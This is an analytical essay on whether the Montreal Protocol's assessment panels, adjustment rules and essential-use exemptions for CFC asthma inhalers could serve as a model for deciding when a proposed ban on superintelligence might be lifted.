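# The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels and essential-use exemptions as a precedent for permitting superintelligence

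## A conditional ban on superintelligence and two models of expert assessment

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence appeal titled *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This is a conditional ban, which governments would lift only when stated conditions hold. In a treaty, each of the two would be a relaxation condition, one that loosens or ends the restrictions once it is met.

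More than 800 people had signed the statement by the first day, according to The Nation's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). FLI's launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the copy cited is dated after the launch), listed among them the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. A July 2026 copy of the statement's page gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In a US poll that FLI also released, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

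One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that the appeal was a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, it resembles the rule that no company may sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted the evidence, although medicines already have regulators and established tests.

### Gaps in the first condition

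The signatories did not specify who would decide whether a scientific consensus exists. A survey of AI researchers, a national academy and a vote of governments could each give a different answer. The UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is now a candidate. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reported that the panel had warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling". But the 2025 text gives the panel no role, and the ability to issue warnings does not give it the authority to certify that a danger has passed.

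It is also unclear what the scientists would have to agree on. The FLI statement uses the words "will be done safely", while a later declaration with the same two conditions, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, uses "can be done safely". A panel could try to use published research to answer the general question of whether superintelligence *can* be safe. But it would need a particular project to assess whether superintelligence *will* be safe, because that depends on who is building it, with what design and under whose supervision. The texts also define the banned AI slightly differently. The FLI statement describes AI that beats all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release has "most", which would extend the ban to weaker systems.

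The signatories set no numerical standard for "broad" or "safely". An online commentary on the appeal, *new statement calls for not building superintelligence*, proposes that the risk of everyone dying, and of humanity losing control of the future, should be very low, though not zero. This is more specific, but two researchers could agree that the risk is one in a thousand and still disagree about whether that is low enough. Further research would not settle their disagreement, because how much risk to accept is a political question.

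The last gap concerns legal effect. The words "not lifted before" make consensus necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban. A finding of consensus might end the prohibition automatically, oblige governments to vote, or go into a report that governments are free to ignore. By September 2026 Aguirre, FLI's president, was calling on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release. A licence needs an official who can approve or refuse a named applicant, and the 2025 statement doesn't provide for one.

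### The IPCC and the Montreal Protocol

The usual model for establishing scientific agreement is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988 and whose members are governments. Volunteer scientists write its reports by assessing published research, without doing new research for it. They state how confident they are in each finding and set out the likely effects of different policies without prescribing one. Governments negotiate climate treaties elsewhere, and the IPCC's findings do not bind them. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. They expected it to struggle with politicisation and with the small amount of scientific research on advanced AI. They listed the IPCC, its counterpart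 for biodiversity, and the Scientific Assessment Panel on ozone as similar institutions.

That panel belongs to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, a 1987 treaty that every UN member state has since joined. Ozone is a form of oxygen, and about 90% of atmospheric ozone lies in the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2002). There it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. The main threat to the ozone layer came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used as refrigerants, as solvents and for blowing foam. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Ozone Layer Protection Glossary* explains that CFCs are stable enough in the lower atmosphere to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet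 light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms that destroy ozone.

A chemical on the treaty's lists is a controlled substance. Besides CFCs, the lists include halons (used in firefighting), the fumigant methyl bromide, and the HCFCs that replaced CFCs in many uses. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added HFCs, which do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate. The Protocol limits how much of each group of substances a Party (a state bound by the treaty) may produce and consume. Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports, so the limits apply to supply, and a firm can often keep using old stock after the deadline.

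The Parties weight most chemicals by ozone-depleting potential (ODP) so that they can add different ones together. NOAA's *Terminology*, a glossary from the US ocean and atmosphere agency, defines ODP as the ozone loss from emitting a gas relative to the loss from emitting the same mass of CFC-11, so CFC-11 has an ODP of exactly 1. The factsheet *ODP values* (2016) gives 10 for halon 1301 and 0.055 for HCFC-22, so a tonne of halon 1301 counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11 and a tonne of HCFC-22 as 55 kilograms. These are legal values, which only the Parties can change, and they can differ from scientific estimates. Successive scientific assessments have put halon 1301 anywhere from 12 to 16, while the treaty value has stayed at 10.

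The treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* let a developing country delay its obligations on the first-listed chemicals by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year. Chemicals added later have their own deadlines. These countries had to reach zero for methyl bromide in 2015 and must do so for HCFCs in 2030, though they keep a small HCFC allowance until 2040 for servicing old equipment and a few other uses.

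After both of those deadlines, the Parties may still permit the production or consumption needed for uses "agreed by them to be essential", or, for methyl bromide, "critical". A government seeking an essential-use or critical-use exemption submits a nomination, a formal request with supporting evidence, and the other Parties decide on it at their yearly conference, the Meeting of the Parties. Exemptions have not stopped the phase-out. According to the Ozone Secretariat, its head said at the November 2026 meeting in Kigali that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

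### The Protocol's expert panels

Article 6 requires the Parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, beginning in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* describes three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel draws on hundreds of scientists to report on the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers how ozone loss affects health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) deals with substitutes, their cost, and requests for exemptions. Based on the panels' findings, the Parties can tighten the limits on already listed chemicals by adjustment, a procedure that binds every Party without ratification.

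Ho and colleagues picked the panel that most resembles the IPCC. TEAP has no counterpart in the IPCC, which never receives governments' applications to emit something or advises on whether to grant them. TEAP advises on exemption nominations, which governments submit in January. A specialist committee reviews them against criteria that the Parties have already agreed, and the Parties decide at the end of the year.

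Under its terms of reference, TEAP may make recommendations when the Parties ask for them, but it "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", and it may not judge the merit of national plans. These rules can coexist because the Parties choose the criteria, and TEAP advises on whether a particular request meets them, not on whether they are the right criteria. Only actual cases can show how well that division holds under pressure.

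TEAP should have about 18 to 22 members, roughly half of them from developing countries. Governments nominate candidates, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years and can reappoint them. The panel includes the two or three co-chairs who lead it, the co-chairs of its technical options committees, each of which covers a sector, and a few senior experts. UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) lists 21 members as of May 2026, ten of them from developing countries. Six were senior experts, although the guideline is two to four.

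Most of the specialised knowledge is in the committees. Their co-chairs appoint the other members, in consultation with TEAP and the governments concerned. A committee should have about 20 members, but two of the five have roughly twice that.

| Committee | Members, May 2026 | Some members' employers |
|---|---|---|
| Foams | 19 | Dow, Huntsman, Kingspan |
| Fire suppression | about 20 | Collins Aerospace, Embraer, Johnson Controls |
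| Methyl bromide | 16 | universities, agricultural institutes, fumigation firms |
| Medical and chemicals | 39 | AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Chemours |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 42 | Daikin, Trane, Danfoss |

The experts' employers include Chemours, which makes fluorinated chemicals that the Protocol controls, and AstraZeneca, which sells inhalers that contain them. One of TEAP's co-chairs works for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The terms of reference exclude anyone who currently represents a Party, but a job in government or the industry does not by itself disqualify a candidate. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups.

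Rules on disclosure and recusal are meant to limit the influence of employers' interests on these people. A conflict of interest is a current interest of the member, or of a partner or dependant, that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count, nor do past interests that can no longer affect the work. Members must declare potential conflicts every year, including patents, shares, jobs, consultancies and advice to governments on ozone policy, and must report any material change within 30 days. They may withhold details to protect national security or commercial secrets, but must then stay out of all discussion of related topics.

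If consultation fails to settle a dispute, three-quarters of TEAP's other members can recuse a colleague from a defined area of work. Committee co-chairs can do the same to their own members, who may appeal to TEAP. Recusal can be partial, for example by letting a member join the discussion but not the decision. Even a fully recused member may answer questions if the panel asks. The rules allow this because the people who know whether an inhaler will work with a different propellant tend to work for companies that make inhalers, and excluding them would leave the panel less informed.

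Observers may not attend meetings, and only members and people they designate may see drafts. Members issue reports by consensus, but the reports must reflect minority views. TEAP may add comments to a committee's final report, but may change it only to make editorial and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept.

This arrangement costs little, perhaps too little to last. UNEP counts over 150 experts on TEAP and its committees, all unpaid, and some TEAP members give up to half their working time. Some companies now refuse to pay for travel or release staff for meetings, and several committees have lost key people to retirement. In Kigali the Parties agreed to restructure the medical and chemicals committee, let the methyl bromide and foams committees report only every two years, and hold some in-person technical meetings less often.

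### The question in two parts

One question is whether expert assessment of superintelligence should feed into a binding decision. On the IPCC model, scientists would report on whether anyone can build it safely, and governments would be free to act on the report or ignore it. On the ozone model, governments would agree on the criteria beforehand, a standing panel would assess the evidence against them, and a meeting with legal authority would then have to grant or refuse permission. The ozone model would fill two of the gaps in the first condition by settling who examines the evidence and what legally follows from a decision. It would also give companies and governments much stronger reasons to pressure the panel.

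The other question is whether a request for an ozone exemption resembles a request to build superintelligence. A government that nominates an essential use asks for a stated number of tonnes of a familiar chemical. The treaty gives a figure for the harm per tonne, and if the Parties grant too much one year, they can grant less the next. Superintelligence has no comparable figure, and correcting a mistake might not be possible. Governments might therefore do well to copy the way the ozone panels feed into binding decisions, but could still find the exemption criteria, written for inhalers and fire extinguishers, of little use for judging a request to build superintelligence.

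## How ozone assessments led to binding phase-out dates, 1990–2007

The 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs from mid-1998. By 1992 the Parties had replaced this with a complete phase-out by 1996, and in 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs. The expert panels reported before each of these decisions, and Articles 6 and 2(9) of the treaty connect their reports to the deadlines.

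### From a panel report to a binding date

The reviews held every four years under Article 6 start with the panels. According to the treaty text in the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Article 6*, the Parties choose the panels' members and decide what the panels must study. The panels report within a year, and the Parties themselves then assess the controls.

Article 2(9) gives governments a quick way to act on that review. On the basis of it, they may change the legal ODP values, the equivalent values for global warming, and the limits on production and consumption. The current text, in UNEP's *Article 2*, sets out these steps:

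1. The Secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all Parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The Parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the Parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every Party of the decision.
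5. Six months later the new limits bind all Parties, including any that voted against them, unless the decision sets a different date.

The Parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote weakens a lone objector's position. Under the article, they "may" adjust the limits but are not required to, so governments can leave a date unchanged even when a panel reports that an earlier one is feasible.

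The voting rule in the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 2* required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. Canada, the United States, Europe and Japan accounted for about 80% of that consumption, so together they could block any decision under this rule. In 1990 the Parties replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, which gave developing countries as a group a veto.

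To add a chemical to the lists, the Parties must amend the treaty, and each government then chooses whether to ratify the amendment. They had to amend it for HFCs, in Kigali in October 2016. The Kigali Amendment entered into force more than two years later, in January 2019, according to *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018), a summary by the think tank IISD. It bound only the countries that had ratified it. By contrast, the adjustments from the London meeting of June 1990 took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991).

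Governments still use amendments for large changes. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) puts the expected saving from the Kigali Amendment at 5.6 to 8.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2100. Now that HFCs are on the lists, the Parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment, but the new limits will bind only the countries that have accepted the amendment.

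The table shows how far the Parties moved the phase-out dates in the three main decisions. The dates are for developed countries except in the last row, and they do not account for exemptions.

| Decision | Chemicals | Previous end date | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs listed in 1987 | none (50% cut from 1998) | 2000 |
| London, 1990 | Halons | none (freeze) | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs | 2000 | 1996 |
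| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons | 2000 | 1994 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Carbon tetrachloride | 2000 | 1996 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Methyl chloroform | 2005 | 1996 |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs in developing countries | 2040 | 2030, with a small servicing allowance until 2040 |

### London, 1990

Governments set up the first panels in October 1988, before the treaty had entered into force. There were four, because technology and economics had separate panels until 1990. Under the terms of reference UNEP published, a working group of governments would combine the four reports and prepare recommendations.

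The combined findings in UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) showed that the 1987 limits were far too weak. The Antarctic ozone hole had appeared when the atmosphere contained about 1.5 to 2 parts per billion of chlorine. By 1989 the level was about 3, and the scientists expected it to at least double over the following century even if every country obeyed the treaty. They now attributed the hole mainly to man-made chlorine and bromine. The models that had guided the 1987 negotiators had left out the reactions on polar clouds that cause the hole. Each further year of CFC emissions at the then-current rate would delay the fall of chlorine below 2 parts per billion by about five years.

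The technology panel, with 110 experts from 22 countries, concluded that by 2000 industry could cut CFCs by at least 95%, eliminate carbon tetrachloride (a solvent used mostly to make CFCs), and cut methyl chloroform, another solvent, by at least 90%. These estimates assumed that HCFCs and HFCs, which were still being tested for toxicity, would prove acceptable. The experts disagreed about halons. Most thought a complete phase-out by 2005 was possible, some supported at most a 60% cut within five years, and others considered any schedule premature until substitutes existed. The economists expected the first half of the CFC cuts to cost little or nothing, but warned that a transition in much less than ten years would be substantially more expensive.

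In London the Parties agreed to cut CFCs by 50% in 1995, 85% in 1997 and 100% in 2000, as set out in UNEP's *Annex I* (1990). This brought the 50% cut forward by three and a half years. They also agreed to end halons in 2000, except for essential uses, and amended the Protocol to cover carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs.

The Parties followed the panels' findings only loosely in these decisions. For CFCs, they chose a complete phase-out rather than a cut of "at least 95 per cent". For halons, they chose a date five years earlier than the one most of the experts had supported, and relied on exemptions in case it proved too early. For methyl chloroform, the panel thought a 90% cut by 2000 was possible, but the schedule in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990) requires a cut of only 70% by then and a phase-out in 2005.

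The order of events also makes it harder to claim that the panels caused the decision. Their work made the 2000 deadline for phasing out CFCs credible, but governments had already announced that deadline in Helsinki in May 1989, six months before the working group finished combining the reports. By the London meeting, many developed countries wanted to finish by 1997, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

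### Copenhagen, 1992

The Parties had promised in London to review the CFC schedule in 1992 with the aim of accelerating it. In June 1991 they asked the newly merged TEAP to study an earlier phase-out, "for example by 1997". The Parties therefore chose what the panel would study as well as the eventual phase-out date.

The panels' chairs summarised the new evidence in UNEP's *Synthesis of the reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991). Scientists had for the first time found significant ozone losses outside the polar regions in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. Summer ozone at 45 degrees north had fallen by about 3.5% between 1979 and 1991. Even with full compliance, chlorine would peak at about 4.1 parts per billion around 2000, and summer losses would reach about 6%. The environmental effects panel estimated that a sustained ozone loss of 10% would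 increase non-melanoma skin cancers by 26%.

Industry had meanwhile moved faster than the technology panel had predicted in 1989. World CFC consumption was already 40% below its 1986 level. Electronics firms were cleaning circuit boards with water or switching to processes that needed no cleaning, and foam makers were using hydrocarbons. TEAP now considered a virtual phase-out of CFCs feasible between 1995 and 1997 (Albritton and Kuijpers, 1999, *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology*).

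The Parties chose a date near the early end of that range. They brought the CFC phase-out forward by four years, to 1 January 1996, and required a 75% cut two years before that. They brought the halon phase-out forward by six years, to 1994. The methyl chloroform date moved the most, by nine years, under the schedule in UNEP's *Annex II*. The Parties also amended the Protocol to set their first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide.

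One of the panels' options was to cut the ten-year delay for developing countries to five years. In 1995 the Parties instead kept the ten years and counted them from the London phase-out dates, not the Copenhagen ones. Developing countries could therefore continue consuming CFCs until 2010, fourteen years after developed countries had stopped.

### The 2007 acceleration for HCFCs

HCFCs had made the fast CFC phase-out possible, and the Parties had always treated them as a temporary substitute. Developed countries were to cut their HCFC consumption by 99.5% by 2020 and end it in 2030. In 1995 the Parties tightened the initial cap for these countries and required developing countries to freeze their consumption in 2016 and end it in 2040. Developing countries could therefore expand their use for two decades, and many did.

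In its 2006 assessment, the Scientific Assessment Panel expected the ozone layer outside the polar regions to recover by about 2049, roughly five years later than it had estimated before, partly because it expected more production of HCFC-22. The Parties asked TEAP to examine further measures, focusing on HCFCs, and had its report by the time they met in Montreal in September 2007. Several governments had already proposed faster phase-out schedules, in part because HCFCs also warm the climate.

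The Parties brought developing countries' freeze forward from 2016 to 2013 and their phase-out from 2040 to 2030, with a servicing allowance until 2040 that averages 2.5% of their baseline a year. The schedule for developed countries changed much less. Their required cut by 2010 rose from 65% to 75%, and they had to end production as well as consumption. Developing countries had the most to do and would have been unlikely to agree without help, and the same decision promised them funding and access to substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions".

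### What caused the tighter dates

People who worked on the panels tend to give them much of the credit. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) attributes the treaty's success partly to independent advice that went to governments "unedited and uncensored for political convenience". Albritton and Kuijpers list the panels' findings beside the decisions that followed, which makes the sequence look orderly. However, both men had led panel work, and the order of events doesn't show that the reports caused the decisions.

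Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the technology panel was more decisive than the atmospheric science. Before 1989, officials could not reliably find out how quickly industry could give up CFCs, because the firms that knew had reasons to play down what was possible. The panel brought together engineers from many companies, including some that used CFCs and had no stake in selling them. The engineers took part because they could learn from one another how to solve their own firms' problems, and their work expanded what industry could do as well as reporting on it. Governments then set deadlines close to the limit of what the panel considered feasible. The deadlines gave companies a reason to look for further alternatives, which the panel then included in its next report.

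Halons offer some support for this. In 1989 no chemical could fully replace them, yet their use fell rapidly in 1991, mostly because organisations stopped releasing the gas in training and tests and prevented accidental discharges. Experts on the halon committee had identified such conservation measures. By 1992 the Parties felt able to end halon production two years before CFC production, although halons had looked like the harder problem.

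The main rival explanation is that industry was developing substitutes anyway. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives began long before the treaty and made political action easier. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, also credits accessible substitutes, along with clear stakes and a small number of stakeholders. In March 1988, before the treaty's panels existed, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Many multinational companies later finished their phase-outs well ahead of the treaty's deadlines.

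This explains the first half of the reductions better than the second. Switching aerosols and flexible foams away from CFCs was cheap, and it saved some firms money. But the 1989 panels expected the new chemical substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Few refrigerator makers would have paid that without a deadline that applied to their competitors too.

US pressure plausibly caused some decisions, but not all. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 and pushed for strong controls before 1987. In February 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that US production of CFCs would end by the end of 1995, and nine months later the Parties adopted the same deadline in Copenhagen. His announcement followed new measurements of ozone-destroying chlorine over the northern hemisphere, so it was partly a response to science, but not to a panel report. In London, however,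 much of the pressure for speed came from Europe. One observer group there calculated that the European Community's proposals would allow about 2 million tonnes of further CFC production, compared with 5.5 million under the proposals from UNEP's head.

Trade measures and money mainly explain why countries joined. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and exports to them from 1993, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. The Multilateral Fund, which the Parties created at their London meeting, pays the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur in complying. Only about 60 countries were Parties at the time, and China and India were not among them. UNEP's head warned at the meeting that there could be no meaningful treaty without incentives for the rest. Without China and India, faster phase-outs in Europe and North America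 would have achieved much less. However, neither the trade rules nor the fund can explain why the Parties chose 1996 rather than 1999 as the phase-out date.

*Ozone and climate governance* (2018) raises a more basic objection about the role of science. It challenges two common assumptions, that science drives policy and that policymakers need one international assessment to speak for all scientists. The treaty's origins support this criticism. As late as 1985, scientists could not clearly distinguish any ozone loss caused by CFCs from natural variation, and governments agreed to the 1987 cuts based on a theoretical prediction, before there was a consensus that CFCs had already done damage.

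The panels seem to have influenced the pace of the phase-out more than the decision to have one. Governments committed to phasing out the chemicals for several reasons, some of them economic. They then needed to know how soon users could manage without each chemical, and TEAP was unusually good at answering that.

### Whether a review has ever loosened a control

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven Meetings of the Parties between 1990 and 2018. None postponed a phase-out date, and most made the limits stricter. The two clearest exceptions widened the uses that the Parties could permit after a deadline.

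Under the London schedule, the Parties could grant essential-use exemptions for halons but not for CFCs. In Copenhagen they brought the CFC deadline forward, but also gave themselves the power to permit essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, after it.

In 2018 the Parties loosened the controls on HCFCs without tightening another control in exchange. The existing rules let developed countries use a small amount of HCFCs between 2020 and 2030, but only to service refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* added three permitted uses: servicing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. It also allowed essential-use exemptions for HCFCs. According to UNEP's *Decision XXX/2*, the Parties acted after TEAP reported a continuing need for HCFCs in laboratories, fire protection and a few niche applications.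 They left the size of the servicing allowance unchanged and asked TEAP to report on stocks and alternatives in 2023 and 2027.

An expert review can therefore lead to a binding relaxation of the rules, but the Parties have made only limited relaxations and have never used a panel report to restore general production of a chemical. The record is better evidence for a process that gradually tightens a ban, with exceptions, than for one that lifts it.

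Under the 1987 treaty, the 50% cut in CFCs would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the Parties, representing at least two-thirds of world consumption, decided otherwise in light of the panels' assessments. Cancelling the cut was harder than adding to it, because a further cut required two-thirds of the Parties but only half of consumption. The Parties removed the cancellation clause in London without having used it, and the same majorities now apply to loosening controls and tightening them. A treaty on superintelligence could revive the older design by keeping its ban in place by default and requiring a larger majority to lift the ban than to strengthen it.

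The Montreal Protocol's adjustments bind every Party, and they were used to tighten controls. Under the same rule, a vote to lift a ban on superintelligence would end the prohibition even for Parties that considered the evidence inadequate. The Protocol lets a country keep stricter rules than the treaty requires, but a domestic ban would not protect it from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

Industry experts would also have different incentives. Companies that sold substitutes for CFCs could profit from an early phase-out, which partly offset the interest of companies that wanted to keep using CFCs. On a panel considering whether to lift a superintelligence ban, many of the best-informed people would probably work for developers seeking permission, and few companies would gain from a refusal.

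Exemptions made it safer for the Parties to set ambitious dates. If TEAP had been too optimistic about how soon users could do without CFCs, the Parties could have allowed some production to continue. There might be no comparable remedy if a ban on superintelligence were lifted because of an overly optimistic assessment.

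## Asthma inhalers: how an essential-use request was judged

When the Parties brought the CFC deadline for developed countries forward to 1996, people with asthma still depended on metered-dose inhalers that contained CFCs. These inhalers are pressurised canisters that release a measured puff of a drug. Patients also use them for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. The first CFC-free inhaler went on sale only in 1994, in the United Kingdom, according to UNEP's *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* (2010). The Parties exempted CFCs for inhalers from 1996 to 2015, so they had to apply the same criteria both when patients had almost no substitutes and after they had many.

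### The four tests

The Parties adopted the criteria in Copenhagen in 1992. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it passes two tests:

- Necessity: the use is "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society", which includes cultural and intellectual life.
- Alternatives: no substitute is available that is technically and economically feasible and also "acceptable from the standpoint of environment and health".

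Even for an essential use, the Parties should permit new production or consumption only if two further conditions hold:

- Minimisation: users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and any emissions from it.
- Stocks: existing supplies, including recycled chemical, are too small or not pure enough, bearing in mind what developing countries need.

The Parties can therefore accept that a use is essential and still refuse new production, for example because a company already has years of stock. They did not define "economically feasible", although two of the four tests depend on it. For an inhaler, the term could refer to the manufacturer's costs or to the price patients pay, and much of the later argument was about that price.

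The decision requires TEAP to advise on the substance, the amount and the number of years, on ways to limit emissions, and on whether old stock could meet the need. TEAP must also advise on how to make substitutes available as soon as possible, taking into account whether regulators have approved them. Regulatory approval matters for medicines because patients cannot use a chemically suitable propellant until a health agency has approved the inhaler that contains it.

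The Parties asked whether patients needed the inhaler and whether something else would serve them as well. An applicant does not have to show that its use is harmless, and the Parties already knew that CFCs from an inhaler destroy ozone just as those from a refrigerator do. They also set no upper limit on the tonnage and required no comparison between the patients helped and the skin cancers caused. This approach was tolerable for a use of a few thousand tonnes a year, but campaigners want superintelligence itself to be safe.

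### One nomination through the year

Russia's request for CFCs to make inhalers in 2014 is a good one to follow, because the experts changed their advice halfway through.

Only a Party can submit a nomination, so a company first has to persuade its own government. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which medical products were essential under American law, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then applied to the Parties each year for the CFCs to make them, as the FDA explained in a proposal to revise its rules.

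The government then prepares a file answering the roughly twenty questions in TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009). For inhalers, the government must give the tonnage for each drug in each country where the company will sell it. It must list the alternatives that the company investigated and explain why they were inadequate. It must also report how much medical-grade CFC is in stock, what the company does to prevent leaks, and when a CFC-free version of each product will be ready. If a regulation makes the CFC necessary, the government must say so and explain what it is doing to change the regulation.

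A government's nomination must reach the Ozone Secretariat by 31 January for a decision that year. The Secretariat forwards it to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which assigns it to the medical committee. Committee members evaluate the nomination individually and then discuss it. They can question experts the government has named, and have sometimes visited factories. TEAP reviews the committee's report and by 30 April either recommends the nomination or states that it is unable to recommend it, but it has no power to reject it.

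Russia asked for 212 tonnes of CFCs. In May 2013 the committee recommended 106 tonnes, or six months' supply, apparently expecting imported CFC-free inhalers to cover the rest of the year.

Governments discuss TEAP's advice at the Open-ended Working Group, a mid-year meeting that prepares decisions for the Meeting of the Parties. Around the time of that meeting, Russia and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) gave the committee new information. According to UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2013), Russia warned that 106 tonnes would cause supply problems and put patients at risk. UNIDO supplied a revised schedule for Russian manufacturers to finish converting to CFC-free inhalers by the end of 2014. The committee also learned that Russia would not add further imported inhalers to its list of free medicines, on which many low-income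 patients relied.

According to UNEP's *Annex IV*, owners of medical-grade CFCs in the United States had announced that they would destroy their stocks in November unless a buyer made a firm commitment. If Russia waited a year to see whether it needed more, those stocks might be gone.

The committee published a reassessment in August, and in October its co-chair told the Parties that the committee now recommended the full 212 tonnes, preferably from existing stockpiles. She added that the conversion project could still be delayed. The Parties approved 212 tonnes for Russia and 235.05 tonnes for China, the amounts UNEP lists in the annex to Decision XXV/2.

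The Parties did not follow the advice on stockpiles as closely. Under the stocks test, new production should be a last resort, but *Decisions adopted by the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (2013) only encourages the two countries to consider stockpiles first and gives them "full flexibility" to use imports or domestic production instead. In the same decision, the Parties expressed concern about Russia's delay and welcomed its intention not to apply again.

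The doubled recommendation could suggest that the committee responds to evidence, or that a determined government can persuade it to change its position, but neither reading is complete.

The new facts were relevant to the alternatives test, since an inhaler that poor patients cannot get for free is hardly an available substitute. But Russia needed CFCs partly because of its own delay, and the Parties could not penalise that delay without risking a shortage of inhalers for patients.

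After the decision, the government divides the amount among its companies. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2006) allocated 1,002.40 tonnes of CFCs to American inhaler makers for 2006, but the rule took effect only on 4 October of that year. The exemption lets a company buy or make the CFCs, but nobody has to supply them.

Governments report what they produced and used under each exemption, and TEAP checks the next request against those figures. Hungary asked for 1.75 tonnes for 2005. It had reported using 0.4 tonnes in 2002 and having 1.2 tonnes left at the end of that year. TEAP called the request excessive and did not recommend it, though Hungary could reapply with better information.

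Each exemption is for a specific chemical, amount and period. The Parties review the amount every year, and every two years the panel reviews whether the use is still essential. In an emergency between meetings, the Secretariat can authorise up to 20 tonnes after consulting TEAP.

### Twenty years of permits

In 1994, the Parties granted the first inhaler exemptions, for 1996 and 1997, in UNEP's *Decision VI/9*. CFC use in inhalers peaked at around 10,000 tonnes in 1997, according to the industry article *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*. Authorisations also peaked in the late 1990s, but the amounts authorised and used could differ because companies could use old stock and developing countries needed no exemption until 2010.

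The table shows the amounts the Parties authorised for selected years. The 1999 figure is the sum of the CFC columns in UNEP's *Annex VI*, nearly all of which are for the three CFCs used in inhalers.

| Year of use | Authorised (tonnes) | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 9,089 | European Union 5,000; United States 3,906; Australia and Hungary 183 |
| 2005 (as approved in 2003) | 3,268 | United States 1,902; European Community 1,030; Russia 336 |
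| 2013 | 600.82 | China 388.82; Russia 212 |
| 2014 | 447.05 | China 235.05; Russia 212 |
| 2015 | 182.61 | China |

The Parties rarely refused a request. At their 2003 meeting they approved 5,851 of the 5,868 tonnes requested for 2004 and 2005, or 99.7%, according to UNEP figures. They turned down only Hungary's 1.75 tonnes and 15.2 tonnes that Ukraine wanted for angina sprays. TEAP had declined for the second year running to recommend the angina request, because patients could take the medicine as tablets, skin patches or water-based sprays. Ukraine received the 83.5 tonnes it wanted for asthma and COPD. Three years later, according to UNEP's *Annex III*, the Parties approved in full the European Community's request for 535 tonnes and the American request for 385.

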